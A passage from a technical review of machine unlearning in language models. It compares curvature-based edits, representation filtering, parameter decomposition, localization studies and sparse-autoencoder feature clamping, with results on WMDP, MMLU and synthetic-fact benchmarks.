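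Accuracy fell most on rare facts. The model's accuracy in naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value, but its accuracy in naming the largest city of a country hardly changed. The link to frequency is approximate, because Merullo and colleagues used figures for an older model to order these kinds of fact roughly by how often the two halves of a fact appear together in training text.

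The edit therefore removes a type of processing rather than knowledge of a particular subject. If a developer used it to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses, the model would lose obscure facts about companies and poets as well as viruses, and would probably keep the best-known facts about viruses. The developer can choose only which layers to edit and how much curvature to keep. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether arithmetic suffers because the model has memorised sums or because exact calculation needs precise directions that few other tasks use. They don't claim to have fully removed the memorised text, and they expect that further training could bring it back.

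### Comparing the forget set with the retain set

An editor can aim at a subject by bringing back a forget set and keeping the rotated basis. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, do this with a method called K-FADE. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and F the K-FAC estimate of the Fisher information on the retain set. A small change Δ to the weights raises the forget loss by about gᵀΔ and changes the model's predictions on the retain set by about ½ΔᵀFΔ. For a fixed amount of change on the retain set, the forget loss rises most when

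Δ is proportional to F⁻¹g.

In the K-FAC basis, this formula divides the forget gradient along each direction by the retain curvature along that direction. If two directions have the same forget gradient but retain curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the weights move 100 times as far along the flatter one. In practice, K-FADE adds a small constant to every curvature, because many of the estimated curvatures are close to zero and dividing by them would make the steps very large.

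McKinney and colleagues applied eight such steps to Zephyr-7B, four targeting biology and four targeting cybersecurity. They compared the result with a model treated with RMU.

| | Original | RMU | K-FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.3% | 30.4% | 30.1% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.7% | 27.1% | 27.7% |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| Change in predictions on everyday instructions | 0 | 0.053 | 0.029 |

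The last row is the average KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, over 30,000 instructions that neither method trained on. By this measure, K-FADE did a little over half as much collateral damage as RMU, although the two are about equal on the exams. The remaining damage was concentrated near the target. The answers that changed most were about cell biology, virology and genetics, and some turned into gibberish.

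McKinney and colleagues also tested how much the basis matters. They ran the same method on a smaller model, using questions about invented authors and different estimates of curvature. K-FAC worked much better than a diagonal estimate, which changed the model's other answers far more to reach a similar level of forgetting. Because the loss and the forget set were the same in both cases, this is unusually direct evidence that scoring single weights is part of the problem, though it doesn't show how much overlap is left once the basis is right. Like the other methods they tested, K-FADE also failed a relearning test. Nearly all the biology score returned after 200 steps of further training.

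Whereas K-FADE compares a gradient with a curvature, *CBD* (2026) compares two curvatures, looking for the directions with the highest ratio of forget curvature to retain curvature. This is the ratio R(u) from the previous section, with a small constant added to the retain curvature so that the ratio stays finite. With a constant of 0.01, the highest ratio would be 100 for the two perpendicular features and 3.8 for the three features in a plane. Measuring such ratios in a language model could indicate which of the two obstacles an editor faces, although a small retain set would inflate them. CBD, however, is designed for models that can be reached only through an API, and it computes the directions in a separate probe model.

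*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses only gradients. It splits an unlearning update into rank-one pieces and checks how each affects the forget and retain objectives. It proves that when the two objectives' gradients strongly conflict along a direction, any sufficiently small step along it that improves one objective worsens the other.

That result applies to each direction separately, and a combination of directions can still improve both forgetting and retention. Suppose a step along one direction improves forgetting by 2 and worsens retention by 1, and a step along another improves forgetting by 1 and worsens retention by 2. A full step along the first and 0.6 of a step backwards along the second improves forgetting by 1.4 and retention by 0.2. So a conflict along every direction on the list may only mean that the list uses the wrong basis.

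### Stripping common directions from the update

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) filters the change that unlearning makes to the weights and leaves their existing directions alone. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) began by observing that the update computed to make a model forget that the capital of France is Paris also weakened its knowledge that the capital of Spain is Madrid, 84% as strongly.

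Training on one fact changes a weight matrix by a multiple of δxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The change affects another fact in proportion to the overlap (dot product) between the two inputs, as in the linear regression that Dolgova and Stich studied. The inputs for the capitals of France and Spain are mostly the same, because both represent that the sentence is about capitals, that a country has been named, and that the answer comes next. If the input for France is (10, 1, 0) and the input for Spain is (10, 0, 1), their overlap is 100, and the overlap of France with itself is 101. An update for France therefore affects Spain 99% as much as France. Without the shared first coordinate, the overlaps would be 0 and 1, and the update would not affect Spain.

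Sondej and Yang first tried to filter out the spillover by blocking single weights. They used a third fact, that the capital of Italy is Rome, to predict which weights would cause harm. The filtered update still affected the fact about Madrid 33% as much as a paraphrase of the fact about Paris. Blocking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix, which correspond to individual outputs and inputs, reduced this to 5%. But a single input can contribute to several representations, which they attribute to superposition, so they tried removing directions instead.

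For each MLP module (the blocks of neurons that follow attention), CIR computes the mean and main principal components of the module's inputs x and of the gradients δ at its outputs. It projects these directions out of x and δ before multiplying them to get the update. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the inputs and 36 from the gradients, but anything from 12 to 48 worked about as well. Computing the components on the forget text worked best, and presumably also filters out what is common to biology in general.

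Like the K-FAC edit, CIR assumes that common directions are general and rare ones are specific. The K-FAC edit deletes everything in the rare directions, whereas CIR changes them only as the forget text requires, so it can target chosen facts.

They tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They stopped unlearning once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, whereas the K-FAC edit raised the loss on ordinary text in OLMo-2 7B by about 6%. To test whether the knowledge would return, they then trained the model for 100 passes on other facts from the same field. After this relearning, CIR's reduction in accuracy was more than 30 times that of Circuit Breakers, the best existing method they tried, which trains a model's activations on harmful text away from their original directions. CIR took less than three seconds of GPU time per fact.

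A ratio like this can be large because the other method's lasting effect was small. Sondej and Yang also report 30 times less disruption, but this largely reflects the stopping rules, which let the other methods raise the loss by 3%. Under the 0.1% limit, none of the other methods lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. The loss on Wikipedia text is also an average, so it could hide damage to neighbouring subjects.

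CIR's success also doesn't show that superposition was the problem. Like the K-FAC basis, principal components can't separate rare features that overlap. If the parts specific to France and Spain overlapped by 0.5 in the example above, the filtered update would still affect Spain half as much as France.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid the limit on the number of perpendicular directions by learning the directions instead of computing them from averages. It looks for a way to write a network's weights as a sum of components so that each input needs only a few of them. The components don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than a matrix has rows or columns.

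Three versions from overlapping groups of researchers share this aim.

| Method | What a component is | How it decides which components an input needs | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based (APD) | A pattern across all the network's weights | Estimates each component's effect from gradients | Toy networks |
| Stochastic (SPD) | A rank-one piece uvᵀ of one weight matrix | Weakens the other components at random and checks that the output stays the same | Toy networks, later one layer of GPT-2 small |
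| Adversarial (VPD) | A rank-one piece uvᵀ of one weight matrix | Also searches for the most harmful way to weaken the others | A whole language model with 67 million parameters |

APD optimises for components that add up to the original weights, are seldom needed, and each involve as few matrices and as low a rank as possible. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, which limits how large a network APD can decompose. SPD avoids this by using rank-one pieces, and trains a second network to predict how important each piece is for each token.

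*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces VPD, which builds on SPD. VPD's loss has five terms. Two penalise changes in the model's output when unimportant components are weakened, one using random amounts and the other using amounts chosen by gradient ascent to maximise the change. A third favours using few components per token, and a fourth penalises components that are important on many tokens. The fifth keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights.

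The output has to survive any combination of removals because weaker tests allow meaningless decompositions. For example, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training example that reproduces the right output on that example, plus one more that makes the total match the original weights. It would pass a test that removes all the unimportant components together, but it would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. Two components can also cancel each other out, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one is not.

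For unlearning, this requirement is close to the definition of a clean edit. If a component is unimportant for a text about football, deleting it should not change the model's behavior on that text. The results therefore give some idea of how much collateral damage such deletions would cause.

VPD split the 24 weight matrices of the four-layer model into about 10,000 components in use. An average token needs 205 of them. The loss is 2.72 with all the components present, against 2.71 for the original model. When Bushnaq and colleagues weakened the unimportant components at random, the loss rose to 2.84, the same as the original model's after 27% of its training. Under the adversarial search, the output changed moderately after 20 steps of optimisation (a KL divergence of 0.83) and was unrecognisable after 320 (40.2). Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore matter a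 great deal, though an editor is unlikely to choose one by accident.

They also edited the model by hand to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, so that it predicts "o" after the colon of an emoticon but not after other colons. They picked a component that is active on the first character of emoticons and replaced its output direction u with the direction for "o". The edit worked, with some side effects. A low-rank adapter trained on 947 examples did better, with less disruption both near the emoticons and in other text. An adapter trained on ten examples caused less disruption near the emoticons but more elsewhere.

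Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task that the model seemed to have components dedicated to. Even in this favourable case, ordinary training beat the hand edit once there was enough data. But they tried only one way of editing the component, and they expect better ones to exist.

### How far decomposition has scaled

The May 2026 announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Results published that September are less encouraging for VPD. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. They gave a language model four texts on which a component is active and one from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The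 language model succeeded 37% of the time on components from GPT-2, 20% on those from Gemma and 22% on those from Qwen.

Their own method, ASPD, scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It trains a sparse autoencoder and the weight components together and pairs each component with one feature, so that the component is active only when its feature is. It also checks the components against the matrix's output, whereas VPD relies on the model's final output, which in a large model comes many layers later. Adding this local check to VPD helped only a little. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and covers only single matrices, so a better-tuned VPD might do better.

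Cao and colleagues then tested how precisely they could edit the weights. They chose features from a separately trained sparse autoencoder, found the components that most influenced them, and subtracted those components from the weight matrix. They scored each edit by dividing the change in the chosen features by the change in all the others. In Qwen, ASPD components scored 6.7 times as high as random ones for a single target feature and 11.1 times as high for a set of features. VPD components did no better than random ones.

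The absolute scores were low even for ASPD, where the change in the chosen features was only about 5% of the change in the others. There are far more of the others, so each may have changed very little, but such an edit is still far from affecting only one feature. ASPD also drops some of the constraints that VPD uses to keep its components separable, after those constraints gave mixed or negative results in tests.

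Shi and colleagues note that parameter decomposition has been demonstrated only on a smaller scale than activation dictionaries. Its largest application to a whole model covers all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small. Researchers have trained a sparse autoencoder, which is a type of activation dictionary, with 16 million features on GPT-4.

### Do weight components escape superposition?

Weight components can outnumber dimensions, but they still read from and write to the same crowded layers. The three features in a plane show what this means for an edit. Suppose a matrix W passes all three on to another two-dimensional layer, where they keep their directions. It then consists of three components,

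W = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ.

This is a correct decomposition, with one component per feature. If the first feature is active alone, its reading in the next layer is 1.5. Deleting its component lowers the reading only to 0.5, a third of its original value, because the other two components overlap with the first feature and pass part of it on. The deletion also weakens each of the other two features by a sixth. When the second feature is active alone, for example, its reading falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

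The result is different if the next layer has a separate neuron for each feature. Each component then writes to its own neuron, and deleting the first component silences only that neuron. But the first feature is still present in the original layer, where other parts of the network can read it.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for this kind of interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model in terms of "virtual weights", which give the direct effect of one token or learned feature on another. A virtual weight is mostly the overlap between the direction one part of the model writes to and the direction another part reads from. The model has about 331 million virtual weights, which all have to pass through a shared space of 256 dimensions.

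Some virtual weights only make predictions worse. For example, the largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN", as in ACETYLCHOLINE, favours "utions" as the next token, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Training leaves this weight in place because other virtual weights usually outweigh it, and because removing it would disturb others that share the same dimensions.

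Turner and colleagues ranked the virtual weights by a Fisher estimate of their effect on the output, and most barely mattered. Removing the bottom 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But keeping only the top 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, badly damaged the model's predictions. In a random sample, about 48% of virtual weights lowered the loss on average. They conclude that this basis is still dense and that finding a better one is more promising than improving the scores used for ranking.

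An editor can't simply delete the harmful virtual weights, because they are products of the model's matrices and not parameters in their own right. With three input tokens and three output tokens in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another, the nine virtual weights form the table

[1, −0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 1, −0.5; −0.5, −0.5, 1].

This table has rank two, as it must if everything passes through two dimensions. Setting only one entry to zero raises the rank to three, so no choice of directions in the plane can produce the edited table. Any change to the real parameters that removes one virtual weight must also change others.

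The components of APD and VPD differ in this respect because they are pieces of the actual weights, so an editor can subtract them. Turner and colleagues still expect similar interference between them, since components in successive layers also pass information through a shared space. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a related effect in their method, where an adversary can combine small amounts of noise from many unused components until the output changes. They suggest tolerating this as long as nobody would choose those combinations in practice.

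## Whether methods edit the weights that store the knowledge

Removing knowledge by editing parameters is easiest to justify if the best weights to edit are the ones that store that knowledge. Localization means finding those weights or, more generally, the model components responsible for particular knowledge or behaviour.

It is hard to check whether a localization method has found the weights that store a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that it is circular to score every weight by its importance to the fact and treat the highest-scoring weights as the correct answer. Another method could select the same weights, and both could still be wrong. A successful edit doesn't show that the method found the right weights either, because editing other weights might have worked just as well.

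### Overwriting facts away from their traced location

Causal Tracing is a localization method that takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds noise to the subject's name, which here lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. The method then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time. If this brings the answer back, those layers count as a location of the fact. The developers of the fact-editing method ROME used Causal Tracing to choose which layers to edit.

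*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ROME works better in the layers that Causal Tracing identifies. They edited 652 facts in GPT-J at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that Causal Tracing placed there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

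ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. An editor can apparently overwrite a fact at nearly any layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, including erasing facts. Tracing results were related to success in only one of them, and even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

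### Training facts into known weights

Causal Tracing may simply be a poor localization method. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance where a model would store its facts. They worked with value vectors, each of which consists of the output weights of one neuron, and with questions about invented authors. The experiment had three steps:

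1. Train the whole model on the retain set.
2. Choose a random 10% of the value vectors and train only those on the forget set.
3. Run unlearning on either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

They repeated this with four unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and combines forgetting and retention over a range of unlearning strengths. Knowing the storage site made almost no difference to this score. The average scores for the right and wrong vectors never differed by more than 0.007, and no difference was statistically significant.

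They also trained the model to match, at each MLP layer, the output of a model that had never seen the forget set. Changing the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as changing the right ones, so other weights can compensate both inside the network and at its final output.

Lee and colleagues also compared existing localization methods with random selection in models that had learned the facts through ordinary training. The table shows scores for unlearning with NPO, a method similar to gradient ascent that makes smaller updates once an answer has become unlikely. Each method selected 10% of the value vectors.

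| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Strongest activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

MemFlex looks for places where the gradient on the forget set is large and points in a different direction from the gradient on the retain set. WAGLE is the closest to the curvature scores discussed earlier, because it uses an average of the Hessian's diagonal to set how heavily it penalises conflict with the retain set. In two follow-up tests, one with 5% of the vectors and one with RMU, WAGLE scored 0.005 above random selection. When it selected single weights, as its developers intended, it scored 0.004 below random selection.

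### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether forgotten facts would return after further training, which Lee and colleagues did not. Their experiments were also larger, and they knew which weights stored the facts. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on general text mixed with details about 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in all but the last two layers.

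Material about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while general text could change any weight. SGTM restricts training in a similar way, but it reserves whole attention heads and neurons, whereas LACUNA reserves individual weights scattered across the network. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorise enough of the data to be useful. Three groups supply the retain set and the other three supply the forget set, so the forget set is stored in 15% of the eligible weights.

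To measure localization precision, Boglioni and colleagues score every weight by how much unlearning changed it. They calculate the probability that a random weight from the storage site has a higher score than a random weight from elsewhere. This probability, called the AUC (area under the curve), is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect precision. Suppose unlearning changes two storage weights by 0.5 and 0.1, and three other weights by 0.3, 0 and 0. The storage weight has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The researchers also try other scores, such as whether a change reverses the effect of the original training, and report the highest AUC for each method.

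The experiment compared three existing methods with an oracle. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, can change any weight. MemFlex trains only the parts of the model it selects. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and is designed to avoid directions that other stored facts use. The oracle is given the storage site and changes only the weights there, using plain gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. The table shows the results of removing email addresses.

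| | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1B model** | | | | |
| Forgotten tokens still predicted | 63.2% | 36.8% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| Retained tokens still predicted | 58.8% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Change in MMLU accuracy (points) | +0.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.915 |
| **7B model** | | | | |
| Forgotten tokens still predicted | 37.1% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
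| Retained tokens still predicted | 69.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change in MMLU accuracy (points) | +0.2 | −1.5 | −28.8 | −1.5 |
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.911 |

Good output scores clearly don't show that a method edited the right weights. SimNPO removed most of the addresses from the 1B model with precision barely above chance. In the 7B model, MemFlex matched the oracle on the first three measures with an AUC of 0.500. (It did worse on another measure. The model still ranked the retained tokens first, but gave the full answers almost no probability.)

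The oracle's high AUC follows from its design, because it can change only the weights that store the knowledge. The more informative result is that editing those weights removed the addresses, kept the retained facts and did little damage to general ability. An editor can therefore remove knowledge separately from single weights scattered through a network, if training put it there. The six groups have separate weights but share the same activations, so their features can still overlap.

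Boglioni and colleagues then gave each model a relearning test. They trained it briefly on personal data outside the forget and retain sets, and made 200 attempts to extract the data of 100 forgotten people. The oracle's model leaked the email addresses of the fewest people, while the models treated with MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked those of many. But SimNPO resisted the test as well as the oracle for phone numbers and driver's licences, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model.

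These results don't establish that the oracle did better because it had the right weights. It also changed fewer weights than SimNPO and used a different loss, and Boglioni and colleagues don't report applying the oracle's method to a random 15% of the weights as a control. Lee and colleagues had such a control but didn't test relearning. LACUNA also makes retention easier because the data to forget and the data to keep are of different kinds, for example email addresses and phone numbers. Some methods had performed poorly when both were of the same kind.

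Ordinary training also doesn't confine facts to chosen weights. *LACUNA* acknowledges that knowledge may not be very localized in standard models. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies parameter vectors in two existing language models that seem to encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. Deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts. This is evidence that some knowledge can be located and edited without special training, though the evidence covers only concepts for which such vectors could be found.

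### How the wrong weights can produce the right output

A model with two weights can show why these experiments seem to disagree. Let the output be y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights start at zero. An experimenter trains the model to output 1 for the input (1, 1), but lets only w₁ change. The weights become (1, 0), so w₁ stores the whole answer.

Someone else now trains the output for this input down to 0. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, and both inputs are 1, so both weights change by the same amount, ending at (0.5, −0.5). The gradient does not indicate which weight changed during the original training. The AUC is exactly 0.5, although the model no longer gives the answer.

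The table compares this with changing only one weight. The input (1, 0) could be a reworded version of the question, and (0, 1) an unrelated question. The last column shows the result if further training on the unrelated question restores its original output of 0, which sets w₂ back to zero.

| Weights changed | New weights | Original question | Reworded question | Unrelated question | Original question after further training |
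|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| w₁ only | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w₂ only | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

All three edits remove the answer to the original question. But if the storage weight is unchanged, the reworded question still produces the answer, and the answer returns after further training that never uses the original question.

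The example exaggerates the damage to the unrelated question. A real network has so many weights that training on a retain set can often adjust some of them to compensate, keeping the retained answers intact. This may be why the wrong vectors did as well as the right ones in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

### Editing the layers that look up facts

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that where an edit is made can affect how robust it is. They distinguish layers that look up a fact from later components that turn it into an answer. Methods such as Causal Tracing measure effects on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected them to favour the later components and leave the fact itself in the network.

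They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then trained the model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen layers. They compared this with editing the same number of parameters chosen by Causal Tracing or at random, and with editing the whole model.

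The differences were clearest when the researchers asked about the sports in a new format, multiple choice. Models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. In a relearning test, the researchers retrained each model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten information in models with edited lookup layers, compared with as much as 63% in models whose edited components were chosen by Causal Tracing. In the latter models, a classifier could still identify nearly all the original sports from the activations of early layers.

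The relearning evidence comes from this task alone. When Guo and colleagues edited a wider range of facts, the old answers didn't return with any of the methods, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods. When they changed the sport of every basketball player, the choice of where to edit mattered little.

Guo and colleagues present their work as a qualification of the earlier finding by Hase and colleagues, and the two are compatible. Both found that Causal Tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. The results of Lee and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a benefit from localization, because Lee and colleagues knew exactly where the knowledge was stored. But their right and wrong vectors were both scattered over the whole model, so an edit to the wrong ones could still act at the same stage of processing, whereas Guo and colleagues compared different stages. The stage at which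 an edit acts may therefore matter more than which individual weights it changes.

Localization may also work better for facts than for skills. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that it helps mainly with knowledge in MLP layers. For skills that depend on attention, training changes the relevant components so much that an earlier localization soon becomes outdated.

### Fisher scores and random selection

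Boglioni and colleagues didn't test SSD or any other method that selects weights by Fisher information. In the two-weight example, both inputs are 1, so both weights get the same diagonal Fisher score. The same would probably happen in LACUNA, because its storage weights are a random selection and so, on average, connect the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the other weights.

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) compared selecting weights by Fisher score with selecting them at random in a ten-class image classifier. They removed one class at a time by training on random labels, letting only the selected half of the weights change. To test whether the class was still recognisable inside the network, they averaged the internal features of five images from the class and measured how many of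 its other images could be identified by closeness to that average.

| Weights allowed to change | Images of the removed class identified |
|---|---|
| Largest gradients on the forget set | 93.2% |
| Highest diagonal Fisher scores | 93.4% |
| Random half | 93.9% |
| All | 93.6% |
| Model retrained without the class | 41.5% |

The selection made no meaningful difference. Habbati and colleagues attribute this to the gradients, which were already concentrated in the later layers (about 92% of their squared size) before any weights were restricted. When they froze the last block and the output layer so that only earlier layers could change, a linear classifier could still separate the removed class, so editing an earlier stage is not always enough. The experiment isn't a direct test of SSD, which compares scores on the forget set with scores on all data and shrinks the selected weights instead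 of training them.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested a Fisher-based selector, which uses the same ratio of forget score to retain score as FILA, on LACUNA's 7B model. It compared the selector with other ways of choosing the same number of weights, and scored each by its gain in forgetting minus its collateral damage. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

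| Selection | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.11 | 1.04 |
| Fisher ratio | 5.36 | 1.61 |
| WAGLE | 6.25 | 1.47 |
| MemFlex | 6.37 | 1.75 |

All three selectors beat random selection here. On questions about invented authors, however, random selection beat WAGLE and MemFlex, as Lee and colleagues had also found, and did about as well as the Fisher ratio. Whether a selector helps seems to depend on the data and the unlearning loss.

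The better results on LACUNA can't come from finding the storage weights. Qian and colleagues selected whole columns of a weight matrix, each containing thousands of weights. Since LACUNA scatters its storage weights at random, they make up about 15% of the eligible weights in every column. Some columns must be better to edit for another reason, perhaps because changing them affects the forgotten answers more or everything else less.

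Qian and colleagues also tested whether the place that stores a fact is the better place to edit it, in a controlled experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained synthetic facts either into the model's own weights or into a low-rank adapter. A localization score identified the storage site almost perfectly (AUC 0.98). But unlearning through an adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, so the storage site was the better place to edit for only 17 of them.

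## Suppressing dictionary features while the model runs

Unlike the K-FAC basis, the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have many more entries than the layer has dimensions, so each overlapping feature can have its own entry. An editor can pick the entries that respond to a subject and suppress them each time the model runs, without changing any weights.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

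An SAE rewrites the activations h of one layer. Its encoder turns h into a long list z of feature activations, most of them zero, and its decoder turns this list into a reconstruction ĥ of the original activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form as

z = ReLU(W_E h + b_E) and ĥ = W_D z + b_D.

Training runs over the activations from a large body of text and minimises

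‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to describe each token with few entries. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry is a learned feature. Row j of W_E is the direction along which the SAE detects feature j, and column j of W_D is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction.

For the three features in a plane, an SAE could use w₁, w₂ and w₃ for both detection and reconstruction, with no biases. It then reconstructs any feature perfectly if that feature is active alone, as the toy model does. When two features are both active at strength 1, it detects both, but the reconstruction is half the correct length.

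### Clamping a feature only when it fires

The usual edit sets a learned feature to a fixed value −c whenever it fires (zⱼ > 0). If its decoder direction dⱼ has length one, this changes the activations by −(c + zⱼ)dⱼ. The edit changes nothing on other tokens, so it avoids the harm of deleting a direction from every input, though similar harm can still arise in other ways.

A learned feature may fire on text unrelated to the target, and a negative clamp then changes the activations much more than setting the feature to zero would. Suppose it fires on 1% of retained tokens, always at strength 2. Setting it to zero moves the activations by an average squared distance of 0.04. Clamping it to −20 moves them by 4.84, or 121 times as much.

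Decoder directions also overlap, so clamping a feature to a negative value can add false information as well as remove true information. When only the first feature of the triangle is active, setting it to zero correctly gives the same activations as an empty input. Clamping it to −2 instead changes the activations to −2w₁. This equals 2w₂ + 2w₃, so later layers receive the same input as if the other two features were both present at strength 2.

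The third drawback is reconstruction error. If the model continues from ĥ instead of h, it loses whatever the dictionary did not capture, even on tokens where the editor suppresses nothing. In gemma-2-2b-it, one of Google's small chat models, this substitution alone raised the loss on ordinary web text by 0.89, which more than doubles perplexity. An editor can avoid this by calculating the error h − ĥ before the clamp and adding it back afterward, as Karvonen and colleagues do in several of their tests. But any part of the target knowledge that lies in the error then passes through unchanged.

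### Biology questions in two Gemma models

The figure of 0.89 comes from *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, in which Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) carried out the first careful test of clamping as a way to remove knowledge. They gave the WMDP biology questions to gemma-2-2b-it and an older model, gemma-2b-it. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. The older model answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly at first but only 172 in every order. Even these 172 are an imperfect test of knowledge, because the model chose the right answer to 39 of them in every order without seeing the question.

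To choose features, Farrell and colleagues measured how often each one fired on biology papers and on Wikipedia text. They discarded those that fired on more than a set share of Wikipedia tokens, such as 1%, and took the most frequent biology features from the rest. For the older model, they also tried a gradient-based method that estimates how much each feature favours the correct answer, then drops features that worsen the model's answers to unrelated questions when clamped. This method had slightly fewer side effects.

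The case study is feature 9163, from an SAE with about 16,000 features at the middle layer of gemma-2b-it. It fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, and its activation reaches 10.9 on WMDP text and 2.6 on ordinary web text. One WMDP question asks why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The model chose the correct answer, A, with a probability above 0.99.

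| Value of feature 9163 when it fires | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, A stays above 0.99 |
| −5 | Very little |
| −10 to −15 | Probability starts to move from A to C |
| −18 to −20 | C rises above 0.99 |

Accuracy on unrelated questions didn't fall until the clamp went beyond −30. Clamping randomly chosen features that also fire on this question either had no effect or hurt performance elsewhere much more, so the choice of feature mattered.

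However, the edit doesn't look like the removal of a fact. Setting the feature to zero had no effect, so the model must be able to reach the answer without it. The clamp that worked was negative and almost twice the size of the feature's highest recorded activation. It also left the model certain of a wrong answer. A model that had lost the knowledge should guess and be right in about 6 of the 24 orders. This one was right in 5, but for other questions and features the number ranged from 0 to 22.

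Setting features to zero can work if the edit covers enough of them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with a classifier that predicted people's professions but relied on their gender. A person read through the 67 learned features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that influenced the classifier's output, and zeroed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group it had classified least accurately rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while zeroing 55 random features had no effect. However, the edit targeted one cue in one task, which is much narrower than a body of knowledge.

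### Several features at once

Farrell and colleagues then clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 features in gemma-2-2b-it, using a published SAE for its third layer. For the same amount of forgetting, clamping 10 features raised the loss on web text less than clamping 20 or 50. The number of features made no clear difference to performance on unrelated exam questions.

At a similar level of forgetting, clamping hurt performance on the unrelated questions more than RMU did but raised the loss on web text less. We would expect roughly this from an edit that acts only when a feature fires. Most web text never triggers the edit, so the average loss barely changes, but the harm is large where the edit does act. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the side effects were similar to RMU's or larger, and that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve a lot.

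They also tested whether the features' own directions mattered. The chosen features still determined when the edit was applied, but the edit clamped a random feature in place of each one. If this works equally well, the SAE is only detecting when to intervene, and any large change to the activations is enough to disrupt the answer.

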